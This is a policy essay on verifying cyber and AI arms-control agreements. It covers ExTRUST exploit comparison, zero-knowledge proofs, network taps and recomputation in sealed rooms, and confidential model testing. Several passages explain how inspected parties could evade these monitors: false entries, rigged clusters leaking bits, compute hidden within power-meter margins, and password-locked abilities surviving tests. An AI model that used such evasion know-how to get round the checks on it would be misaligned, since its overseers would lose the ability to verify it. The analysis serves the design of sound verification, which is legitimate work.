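States may lose less by comparing their stockpiles than by proving what is in them. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for states to find the flaws that more than one of them holds. A flaw that others also know is less worth keeping, as American officials already recognise when they decide which flaws to disclose. The states that hold it could report it to the software's maker, and the patch would also stop criminals and other governments from using it.

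This avoids much of Roguski's objection to inspection, because a match tells a state only about a flaw that it already knew.

The comparison works only if two states independently describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. Public databases of flaws contain free text, which no two experts would word identically. Reinhold and colleagues therefore use three standard fields: the class of weakness, the platform (the product and its version) and the name of the vulnerable function, a named block of code within the program. A flaw that affects several platforms gets a separate entry for each.

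If this description is too coarse, two different flaws can share an identifier, and a state might give up an exploit that only it had. If it is too detailed, the same flaw may get two identifiers and the states will miss the match. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches, since states would abandon a system that produced false matches. They leave open whether experts would independently write the same identifier. Agreement could be especially hard for commercial software, because compiled programs usually no longer contain the names of their functions.

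Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype in which each state hashes its identifiers and publishes the hashes on a shared ledger. They found it insecure, because anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list.

Suppose a rival picks 20 product versions with 100,000 functions each and tries 500 classes of weakness for every function (the numbers are invented). That makes a billion identifiers. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would hash them all in one second, and every match would reveal a flaw in someone's stockpile. The owner would never find out, because the rival would be working on its own copy of the ledger.

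Reinhold and colleagues estimate that there are about 2⁸¹ possible identifiers, which the same card would need some 77 million years to try. That estimate counts every function name that a programmer could make from up to three English words, but a rival needs to try only the names that real products contain. Slower hash functions would delay the attack without preventing it, and longer identifiers would cause more missed matches.

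A dishonest state could also copy someone else's hash and submit it to the ledger as its own. The owner would then see a match and might give up an exploit that nobody else had.

### A comparison that nobody can see into

ExTRUST's final design replaces the ledger with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose three states want to know how many exploits they hold altogether, and whenever they add, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. A state with 40 exploits could split its number into 712, 905 and 423, which add up to 2,040 and leave a remainder of 40. Each state splits its number this way, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. It then adds up the three parts it has and announces the result. The three announced results add up to the total, but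 no state has seen all the parts of another's number.

Comparing identifiers takes more than addition, and the extra operations require the states to exchange messages. ExTRUST does it as follows:

1. The states jointly work out the largest number of entries that any of them has. The others add random entries until all the lists are equally long.
2. Each state attaches two random codes to every entry, one meaning "match" and one meaning "no match".
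3. The joint computation merges the lists in order, which puts identical identifiers side by side, and compares neighbours.
4. It outputs one of the two codes for each entry, in shuffled order. Everyone sees all the codes, but only the state that chose a code knows which flaw it stands for.

A state learns which of its flaws another state also holds, but not which state, unless only two take part. The rules can also be stricter, for example by reporting a flaw only if at least three states hold it, or only if China and the United States both do. The system does not force a state to disclose a flaw after a match.

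Reinhold and colleagues assume that any participant may break the rules, and that all but one may be working together. They considered comparing the lists in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor, but rejected this because every state would have to trust that the country that made the chips had not built in a backdoor. Warhead inspectors face much the same problem with an information barrier. A United Nations office could also compare the lists, but Reinhold and colleagues doubt that all states would accept this.

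They estimated how long the computation would take, in minutes:

| Most flaws held by any state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The timings come from a random circuit of the same size, not from the actual comparison, which was not run. The test used five servers, with delays that imitated a long-distance network. The slowest case takes about eight hours, which is fast enough if states compare their lists once a week. The amount of work grows with roughly the square of the number of states. A large group could hand the computation to a few servers, but its members would then have to trust those servers not to collude.

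### False entries and missing ones

ExTRUST stops states from copying one another's entries, but it can't test whether an entry describes a real flaw. A state could therefore enter guesses about where its rivals have exploits. A match would confirm the guess and mislead the real owner into thinking that another state had already found the flaw. A thousand random guesses among a billion possible identifiers would have almost no chance of a match, but a thousand suspicious functions picked out by an AI model might do much better. The other states would at least notice a very long list, since every state learns the length of the longest one.

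States could require each entry to include a zero-knowledge proof that the owner has a working exploit. But an ordinary proof would name the program, and it could take a day for a program like OpenSSL. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods.

A state can also leave its best exploits out of the comparison. It would lose the chance to learn that a rival held them too, but would avoid the risk of a false match. So the lack of a match is weak evidence of what either side has. The comparison cannot show how many exploits a state has left out, so it could not verify a treaty that capped stockpiles.

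Other cryptographic methods can prove that something is absent, but only from data that the owner supplies. *zkSBOM* (2026) lets a software supplier prove that a secret list of components includes none with a given flaw. The proof does not cover components that the supplier failed to list. FDD, an American think tank, describes a similar scheme in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). In its pilot, three fictional oil and gas companies answered yes or no about 38 known flaws and proved that each answer followed from a scan of their networks. FDD notes that the guarantee holds only if the scan is complete and truthful. A company that left out a server could produce a valid proof of a false answer.

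These methods might be more useful for weapon-control software. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that proves a secret system meets a public specification. In principle, a state could formally prove that a drone's code never lets it fire without a valid order, without revealing the code. But the paper's methods work on simplified formal models of a system, and inspectors would still have to establish that the drone ran the program in the proof. The state could also keep a different program in reserve.

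### How long the secrecy has to last

A rival can record every message in such an exchange and keep the recording until it can break the protection. A state therefore has to consider how long the protection will last, as well as whether it works today.

Some methods of hiding information work however powerful computers become. In the example of the sum, a state that intercepts two of the three parts of a number learns nothing about the number, because every value of the missing part is equally likely. Other methods work only until someone can solve a certain mathematical problem. Alice's game uses both. The messages in the rounds never reveal her secret, but anyone who could find the divisor's two primes could work it out from the number 23, which she announced at the start. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes even if the divisor had hundreds of digits.

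ExTRUST's secrecy depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and its designers could not have avoided this. Mathematicians have proved that parties who only exchange ordinary messages cannot compare their exploits with unconditional secrecy if half or more of them may be cheating. Two rivals on their own therefore cannot have unconditional secrecy, though three or more states could if they trusted most of the group not to collude.

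Zero-knowledge proofs allow a better trade-off, because their designers can make the hiding unconditional if they let the guarantee against cheating depend on a hard mathematical problem. That suits arms control, because a cheat has to solve the problem while the proof is under way, whereas a spy with a recording has decades. Green and colleagues did not make the hiding unconditional, but their proofs rely only on hash functions and similar tools, which experts expect quantum computers to weaken much less than methods based on prime numbers.

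Cryptographers can quickly lose confidence that a problem is hard. In 2017 the designers of SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, submitted it to a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. After almost five years of public review, NIST moved it to a fourth round in early July 2022. By the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Earlier that year Ward Beullens had broken a version of Rainbow, a signature method among the competition's finalists, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. These attacks make it harder to promise a government that a recorded exchange will stay secret for 20 years, though they do not show that ExTRUST or either of the proof tools is insecure.

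Twenty years of secrecy may be more than a state needs for exploits, because most flaws become public or disappear from current software well before then. Someone who decrypted a 2026 ExTRUST exchange in the 2040s would find few exploits that still worked, but would learn which products the state had been able to break into. A past victim with good records might then work out who had attacked them.

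## Checking AI models without handing over the weights

A few people with ordinary computers can write an exploit, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 700 watts each, use 7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 6,000 American homes. To hide such a project, a state would have to conceal the chips, the building and the electricity supply as well as the software. An inspecting state might therefore learn what it needs by checking how the other side uses its chips, without taking a copy of the weights.

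Baker and colleagues studied this approach for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it says, and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. They would also have to confirm that the known data centres did no undeclared work and that there are no hidden ones.

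### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of monitoring, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Could leave the smallest margin of error | States may distrust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
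| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, for example, to check whether declared work accounts for it | Engineers could add them to existing data centres | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
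| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Simple and almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | A state may be able to do it alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

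They describe the layers as largely independent and believe that any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all six in one of every 64 attempts on average. But the layers probably share some weaknesses. The taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both layers at once. A small, loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

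States would need little preparation to start using the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices those layers need do not exist yet.

### From the network cable to a verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how network taps and recomputation could work together. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and invites experts to find its mistakes. It assumes that the inspected state wants to break the rules secretly, that the inspecting state wants to steal the weights, and that both have hackers as good as any in the world.

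Nuclear states have never agreed on an information barrier that both sides could trust, and Cankaya recommends that AI researchers stop looking for a chip that both sides can trust. Each state would instead use its own computers, and both would have to trust only simple parts without any logic, such as an optical splitter. One type of splitter consists of glass fibres fused together so that the light from one continues into two, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

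The design works as follows for a single request to an AI model:

1. The request enters a group of servers through an optical cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The servers have no other link to the outside. A simple device without software, the tap, receives a copy of the traffic and calculates a hash of each batch.
2. The hashes go to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives an identical copy and recalculates the hashes from its own records, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
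3. The inspected state stores the traffic and writes a list of what each batch contains.
4. At any later time, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. The inspected state supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the model, and whatever else is necessary to repeat the work. At least three small clusters of computers receive the same data. Each state trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts another. Every cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again, and tests the result against the treaty's rules, such as a list of approved models.
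6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, both states receive a short result.

The weights are checked inside the room, and only the verdict leaves it. The hashes commit the inspected state to its records, so it can't change them after learning which batches the other side has chosen. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, so a rival can't record it and decrypt it decades later. The rival could still test guesses against the hashes, which is what made ExTRUST's shared ledger insecure, but here it would have to guess every byte in a whole batch of traffic.

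If the inspected state cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the state may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the two sides must investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room, but a rigged cluster could disagree on purpose to signal a single yes or no. Cankaya therefore wants the states to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

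Recomputing a large model's work takes powerful AI chips, which neither state can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer manages these chips. It gives them the inputs but withholds the answer that the inspected state has claimed, so a doctored chip cannot just return that answer. The small computer then compares the chips' answer with the claimed one.

This comparison works best if an honest recomputation gives exactly the same result, but rounding can change the result when numbers are added in a different order. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such sums, and the order can vary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that software can still reproduce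 a language model's output exactly, given a record of how the original run was set up. The software can also imitate several types of Nvidia chip without having the same hardware. The rounding errors then reveal what hardware and software produced the answer.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to be deployable within months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But a demonstration is far from a device that can withstand a hostile intelligence service. Nobody has yet built one necessary part, a filter that is permanently wired into a chip and removes hidden signals from network traffic.

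Training is also harder to monitor than answering requests. A few hundred chips can answer requests as a self-contained group, so the tap only has to record questions and answers. During training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the monitored group would have to be as large as the cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much faster links inside it.

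### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction f of the declared work is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false case is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1 percent and n = 500, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent.

| Share of work that is false | 500 checks | 5,000 checks | 50,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
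| 0.01% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |

The total amount of work barely matters, so 500 checks are as informative for a billion batches as for a million. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false case. If checks recognised only half of them, the chance of catching the cheat in the first example would fall to about 92 percent.

Cankaya argues for sampling on the grounds that inspectors need to catch a state cheating only once. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. This argument is strong for a forbidden training run, which would generate a great deal of false data, but much weaker if the forbidden act is small. If a model answers a billion requests and one of them asks for an exploit, 500 random checks have a one in two million chance of including it.

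False alarms are the other difficulty. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At that scale, hardware faults could cause false alarms every day even if they spoiled only one check in a million. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheating government blame its violations on faulty equipment. Engineers can reduce faults by testing in advance, but the two governments would still have to agree on how to investigate the rest.

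### Work outside the record

A state might use a declared data centre for work that it leaves out of its records. Power meters could help to detect this, because every calculation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a trustworthy meter might fail to rule out. They express this as a fraction of the work that the machine could have done in the same period at its declared settings.

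In the worst case the fraction is 1.16, so the meter alone sets no useful limit. The energy a chip uses per operation varies too much for a reading to show how many operations it performed. With all the extra checks that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including recomputation of the declared work, the fraction falls to 0.059. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then still hide the work of up to about 590. These upper limits are deliberately cautious, and a real cheat might not be able to hide that much. They suggest that power meters can support recomputation but cannot replace it.

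Neither method covers machines that inspectors don't know about, and finding them depends mostly on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. The ways to find secret projects include intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. The American securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to informants' families as well.

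A state can hide AI research more easily when the work needs fewer chips. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need a bigger cluster and become easier to detect.

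Inspectors also have to detect violations early enough for other countries to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a pause in AI development that one country secretly violates, while the leader stays paused until it has detected the violation and prepared a response. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, detection takes four months and restarting takes three. If the violator gains a month of progress every month, it overtakes the leader before the response begins, even though the monitoring worked. Models are also easy to copy, so inspectors who discover a secret training run after it has ended can do little about the resulting model.

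### Could a proof replace the sealed room?

The inspected state could instead give the inspectors a zero-knowledge proof that it trained a model as declared, which reveals nothing else about the training. The inspectors would check the proof on their own computers and would not need a sealed room.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how to turn an AI computation into such a proof. The owner rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each multiplication becomes many small multiply-and-add equations. The owner then commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results, and proves that the committed numbers satisfy every equation.

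Checking a model's calculations one by one would take far too long, so the inspecting state sends random challenges. Suppose a state claims that multiplying tables A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives table C. Redoing this takes a trillion small multiplications. With a classic shortcut, the inspecting state instead picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final result with C times r. That takes 300 million multiplications, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. Modern proofs use a related method called the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a sum of about a billion terms to 30 short rounds of challenge and response.

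The shortcut relies on exact arithmetic, while AI chips round their results. Proof systems can replace the chip's arithmetic with a simpler approximation, but then the proof covers a slightly different computation from the one the chip ran.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to prove the rounded arithmetic that the chip actually performs. Before training starts, the developer commits to a secret description of it. While the chips work, the system records network traffic and commits to intermediate results in a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. The developer then needs only about 20 hashes to show later that a particular result was among a million. One type of proof covers the start of training, another covers steps along the way, and a third shows that the run obeyed a rule throughout.

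Peigné and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would slow training by a single-digit percentage. They estimate that the alternative, a chip designed for verification, would take six to ten years. They also list thirteen unsolved research and engineering problems.

Earlier judgements were less hopeful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the researcher Yonadav Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya treats proofs as a backup plan until they mature. Their doubts are understandable, since Cheesecloth took nearly a day to prove 1.3 million steps of OpenSSL. At that speed, it would take about 200 million billion years to prove 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold above which an American reporting rule, introduced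 in 2023 and later dropped, applied to AI models. The comparison is unfair to the approach of Peigné and colleagues, because Cheesecloth has to handle any program, while AI training consists largely of the table multiplications that shortcuts suit best. Peigné and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the methods tried so far and deny that it is fundamental.

That argument seems sound, but their estimate is for a first working version. Their design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every input, while many large models, including Kimi K2, use only some of their weights for each input. The design also covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, so a developer could add a dangerous skill later. States that want an agreement before 2029 will have to rely on recomputation, which would also give them more experience of recording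 training reliably.

### Testing a model in the room

Recomputation can show how a state used its chips, but chip use only roughly indicates what the state's models can do. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer on each problem, without new training. An agreement might therefore require states to test their models, for instance to see whether they give useful help with nerve agents.

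A test like this could run in the sealed room. The inspecting state would send in its questions, the clusters would run the model whose hash the taps had recorded, and an agreed program would grade the answers. Both states would learn only whether the score was above or below a limit. Because the weights are in the room, another agreed program could also retrain the model to look for hidden abilities, which inspectors can't do if they can only send it questions.

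Companies have already tried something similar. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's weights or code. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip inside a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip signed a hash of the software it was running. Each side could compare that hash with one from a reproducible build and send in its secrets only if the two matched.

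Both sides also wanted to hide some of their code. Trask and colleagues allowed this as long as the hidden parts used only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. The testers received overall scores, and the enclave then shut down. An earlier trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data, so it had no valuable secrets to protect.

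Google owned the model and also ran the cloud service that hosted the test, so keeping the testers' questions secret depended on the chip's maker not colluding with Google. Companies may accept that risk, but rival states probably would not. ExTRUST rejects such enclaves for this reason. Cankaya's room avoids this risk by having each state bring its own computers. As drafted, however, it protects the questions less well, because the inspected state can watch everything that enters the room. The inspecting state would have to write new questions for every test and might have to leave out classified ones.

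If the model passes, the result certifies only that this model scored below the limit on these questions with these settings. Other questions or better tools might produce a higher score, and a password-locked ability would probably stay hidden. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified score does not show whether the limit makes anyone safer, which requires a separate analysis.

The room would, however, close a gap in ordinary testing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that customers were using the same model that had been evaluated. With taps and random recomputation, inspectors could check that the hash of the model in use matched that of the model they had tested.

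### What better monitoring gives away

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check it, each side might ask for data on the other's chips, including how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. Even if the data show full compliance, the inspecting state learns how quickly its rival can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Over months, a series of individually harmless reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with satellite images and job advertisements, when its next model is due.

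AI makes such inferences easier, and the inspected state has to consider what future systems could extract from data that its rival has stored. Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop:

1. Fear of what the data might reveal leads the inspected state to provide less.
2. The inspecting state becomes less certain that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians who distrust the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification.
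4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the original fear.

Better tools for analyzing monitoring data help detect cheating, but they also extract more secrets from the same data. Improving a monitoring system could therefore make agreement less likely.

Daley proposes a requirement called filterability to slow the loop. The monitoring system would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state verify what the other side had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test what leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other sources. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state. Whether one could is still "conjecture", according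 to Daley.

Cankaya's design meets much of the requirement. The inspected state sees every bit that leaves and can recalculate it, so it doesn't have to take the inspectors' word for what they collected. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts contain at most 1,250 bytes, while the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte. Nobody can read the traffic from the hashes, but if the tap produces one for every batch of fixed size, their number shows how busy the servers were. The inspected state could hide this by sending meaningless extra traffic, but that would use resources, and inspectors would then have to confirm that the extra traffic was meaningless.

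Other researchers are more optimistic about the technology. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data centres easier to verify than rules on weapons, and they made pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make their conclusions more robust. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified. A Lawfare article that builds on a report about international AI verification describes the task as "possible" but "not trivial".

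A state that can prove compliance without revealing the underlying data has less reason to restrict access, and there is less material for better analysis to exploit. This is a good answer to the first step of Daley's loop but a weaker one to the third. A politician who wants the agreement to fail can always describe another way to cheat, and the technical layers have hardly faced the hostile testing that would settle such arguments. Daley recommends that the two sides test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden, as an international group of seismologists did for about two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that experts can revise as they learn.

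### Why military data centres are the hardest case

Companies mainly need to protect their weights, data and methods, and a sealed room could do that fairly well. An army may need to hide even the fact that it is running a certain job. The number of hashes from a military data centre might jump shortly before an attack. The army could disguise the jump by keeping its servers equally busy at all times, but it would then have to pay for wartime levels of activity in peacetime.

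Enforcing a rule about how the army uses its models would be even more intrusive. To confirm that a model had not helped to choose forbidden targets, the inspecting state's computer in the room would have to process real requests from the army's staff. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from such a room could matter. Three bits are enough to identify which of eight cities an army has been studying. Random checks would also tend to miss the most serious violations, since a single forbidden target list is a tiny fraction of the traffic.

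The inspected country would not welcome the equipment itself, because Cankaya's plan places devices built by a rival inside the building, along with sensors, cameras and possibly guards of several nationalities. This could be easier to accept in a commercial data centre than on a base that also handles war plans. Some military computing also happens outside data centres, in drones and other weapons, where none of these methods apply.

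Governments could exempt military data centres from inspection, as the EU AI Act exempts military AI from its rules, but those centres would then be the obvious place to do forbidden work. If each side could hide 5,000 H100 chips, each side's chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months at 40 percent of their maximum speed. An exemption large enough to protect an army's ordinary work could therefore hide a training run of the size that the American government wanted reported in 2023.

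## Agreements that do not require examining code

Two governments that cannot agree on inspections could still agree on rules whose violation would leave evidence elsewhere, such as on a victim's computers or in a company's sales. Neither government would have to reveal its software, but these agreements do little to monitor what each side has, because a file that nobody has used or sold leaves no such evidence.

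| | What others observe | What a breach looks like | Who could detect it | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules on conduct** | The effects of an attack | A state shuts down another's power grid | The victim, security companies and intelligence agencies | Exploits held in reserve, and intrusions nobody has noticed |
| **Export controls** | Sales and other transfers abroad | A company sells hacking tools without a licence | Its own government, or researchers who find the tools on a victim's phone | Anything a state makes for itself |
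| **Confidence-building measures** | Warnings and explanations | A state hides an accident or lies about it | The state the accident affects, perhaps much later | Accidents with no effect abroad, and weapons that work as intended |

### Rules on conduct

In 2015 a group of experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Roguski describes the resulting approach as one in which UN bodies develop the norms and clarify how international law applies, while governments try to enforce the rules by publicly naming attackers (attribution) and imposing sanctions.

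Judging conduct avoids the problem of defining a cyber weapon. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a 2024 study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, cites research which found that many such tools are weapons only when used in a particular way. Judging conduct also doesn't require anyone to examine code, so an agreement based on it is a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms.

Attribution is harder than detection. The victims of WannaCry knew in May 2017 that someone had locked their files, but the United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December. An accuser may also face a transparency–security trade-off between proving its case and protecting its sources. If it identified the attackers by breaking into their network, it would probably lose that access by publishing the evidence. Some experts have proposed a consortium of non-governmental investigators with a common,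 open method, but according to the Stimson Center the idea has gained little political support. Such a group could study the victims' computers but would presumably see few intercepted messages.

Roguski concedes that attribution and sanctions have had only limited influence on adversaries. Better investigation alone would not solve this, since a state that is certain to be named may still attack if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the sanctions. He suggests that international institutions review how states follow the rules, and that states report to the UN Secretary-General how they think international law applies.

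The rules also have a gap on espionage. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders got into the source code of a widely used network management program, and the company's update servers delivered the infected version to customers. Roguski criticises the view, which he traces to the Pentagon's general counsel, that an intrusion without significant adverse effects breaks no international law. On that view, the law might not cover even an operation as large as SolarWinds.

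One UN norm does concern what states possess, because it encourages them to report vulnerabilities. But nobody outside a government can tell when it decides not to report one. While the NSA kept EternalBlue secret, other countries had no way of knowing there was anything to report.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 states to control exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. It defines "intrusion software", which would include Stuxnet, as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract data or change a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

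The arrangement's entry on intrusion software covers the components that generate, install or control such software, but not the software itself, according to the Stimson Center. This is narrower than Roguski's description of the arrangement as controlling exports of intrusion software. France and Britain proposed the entry in 2013, after revelations that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The aim was to regulate the producers without restricting the people targeted with the software. If the entry had covered the software itself, a journalist who crossed a border with an infected phone might have counted as an exporter.

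Security researchers still found the entry much too broad. When the United States set out to apply it in 2015, they objected that it could cover tools for testing a customer's defences and hinder people from reporting flaws to colleagues abroad. The members added exemptions in 2016 and 2017 for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. These exemptions depend on the exporter's purpose, so a licensing official may have to judge why someone is sending code as well as what it does. The Stimson Center notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty.

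Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself what to license. Under the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, any member could in effect veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Under Wassenaar, if one member refuses to sell a sensitive item and another then approves an essentially identical sale, the second only has to notify the others within 60 days. That is slow for software, which the buyer could be running within an hour of the licence being granted.

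The arrangement's membership further limits its controls. China and Israel are not members, although Israel applies the same lists under its own law. Russia is a member and, according to the Stimson Center, has increasingly blocked new entries to the lists since 2022. One study of arms imports found no clear sign that the arrangement had changed the trade, but it covered conventional weapons and so provides little evidence about software.

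Export controls can slow the spread of hacking tools to countries that cannot make them, but they do little to limit governments that write their own exploits. Those governments can build a stockpile without exporting anything. Roguski doubts that states would accept similar limits on their own hacking tools, because their police and intelligence services rely on breaking into computers.

### Does a secret capability matter before anyone uses it?

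The Stimson Center concludes that regulating behaviour and outcomes is more likely to succeed than regulating technologies, whose definitions keep changing. Roguski also wants states to improve the rules on conduct, because he thinks inspections of cyber weapons will not work. But a state can gain an advantage from software without using it, which is a problem for both positions.

A zero-day is most valuable the first time its owner uses it. If a state saves its exploits for the opening hours of a war, others will see that it has broken a rule on conduct only after the damage is done, and the threat of sanctions does little to deter a government that has already decided to fight. In this case, which matters most, the rule would fail UNIDIR's standard of detecting a violation in time for others to act.

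Preparation for an attack can also look like espionage. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks in the United States for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denies this. A rule that prohibited only harmful effects would not have applied, because the hackers had not yet disrupted anything.

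AI may give an advantage even earlier. Daley points out that a large enough lead in advanced AI might be decisive. As soon as a country suspected that a rival had a model that finds vulnerabilities much faster than its own, it would have to plan around that model. The rival could use the model for months to strengthen its own defences or speed up its research without launching an attack that another country could attribute.

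For exploits, however, this objection shows only that rules on conduct are inadequate, not that inspection would be better. Inspectors would make any exploit they saw useless, and they would miss any that were hidden from them. Governments can reduce the harm from hidden exploits by improving their own security, as Roguski recommends, without the other side's cooperation. The objection is stronger for large AI models, because monitoring data centres could give some warning before anyone used the model. The preference for regulating behaviour is therefore well founded for the cyber tools that Roguski and the Stimson Center were writing about, but much less so for large AI models.

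### Hotlines and incident notices

Confidence-building measures address a different danger, that one side will mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Lonergan defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that they don't enter a conflict by accident. A well-known example is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened as an encrypted telegraph link in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

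A recent American mistake shows what an AI incident might involve. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), which cites CNN, an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship on the high seas as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped write it. If the ship had been Chinese and they had boarded it, a prompt explanation might have kept Beijing from treating the boarding as a deliberate provocation.

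States can accept notification agreements fairly easily because the sender of a notice decides what goes into it. For the same reason, a notice is weak evidence of what happened. A government could describe a failed attack as a malfunction, and the recipient would have to check that account with its own intelligence. A complete and honest notice might also harm the sender. To explain how an AI agent had accidentally broken into a foreign network, the agent's owner might have to describe the exploit it used, and the other state could then patch the flaw.

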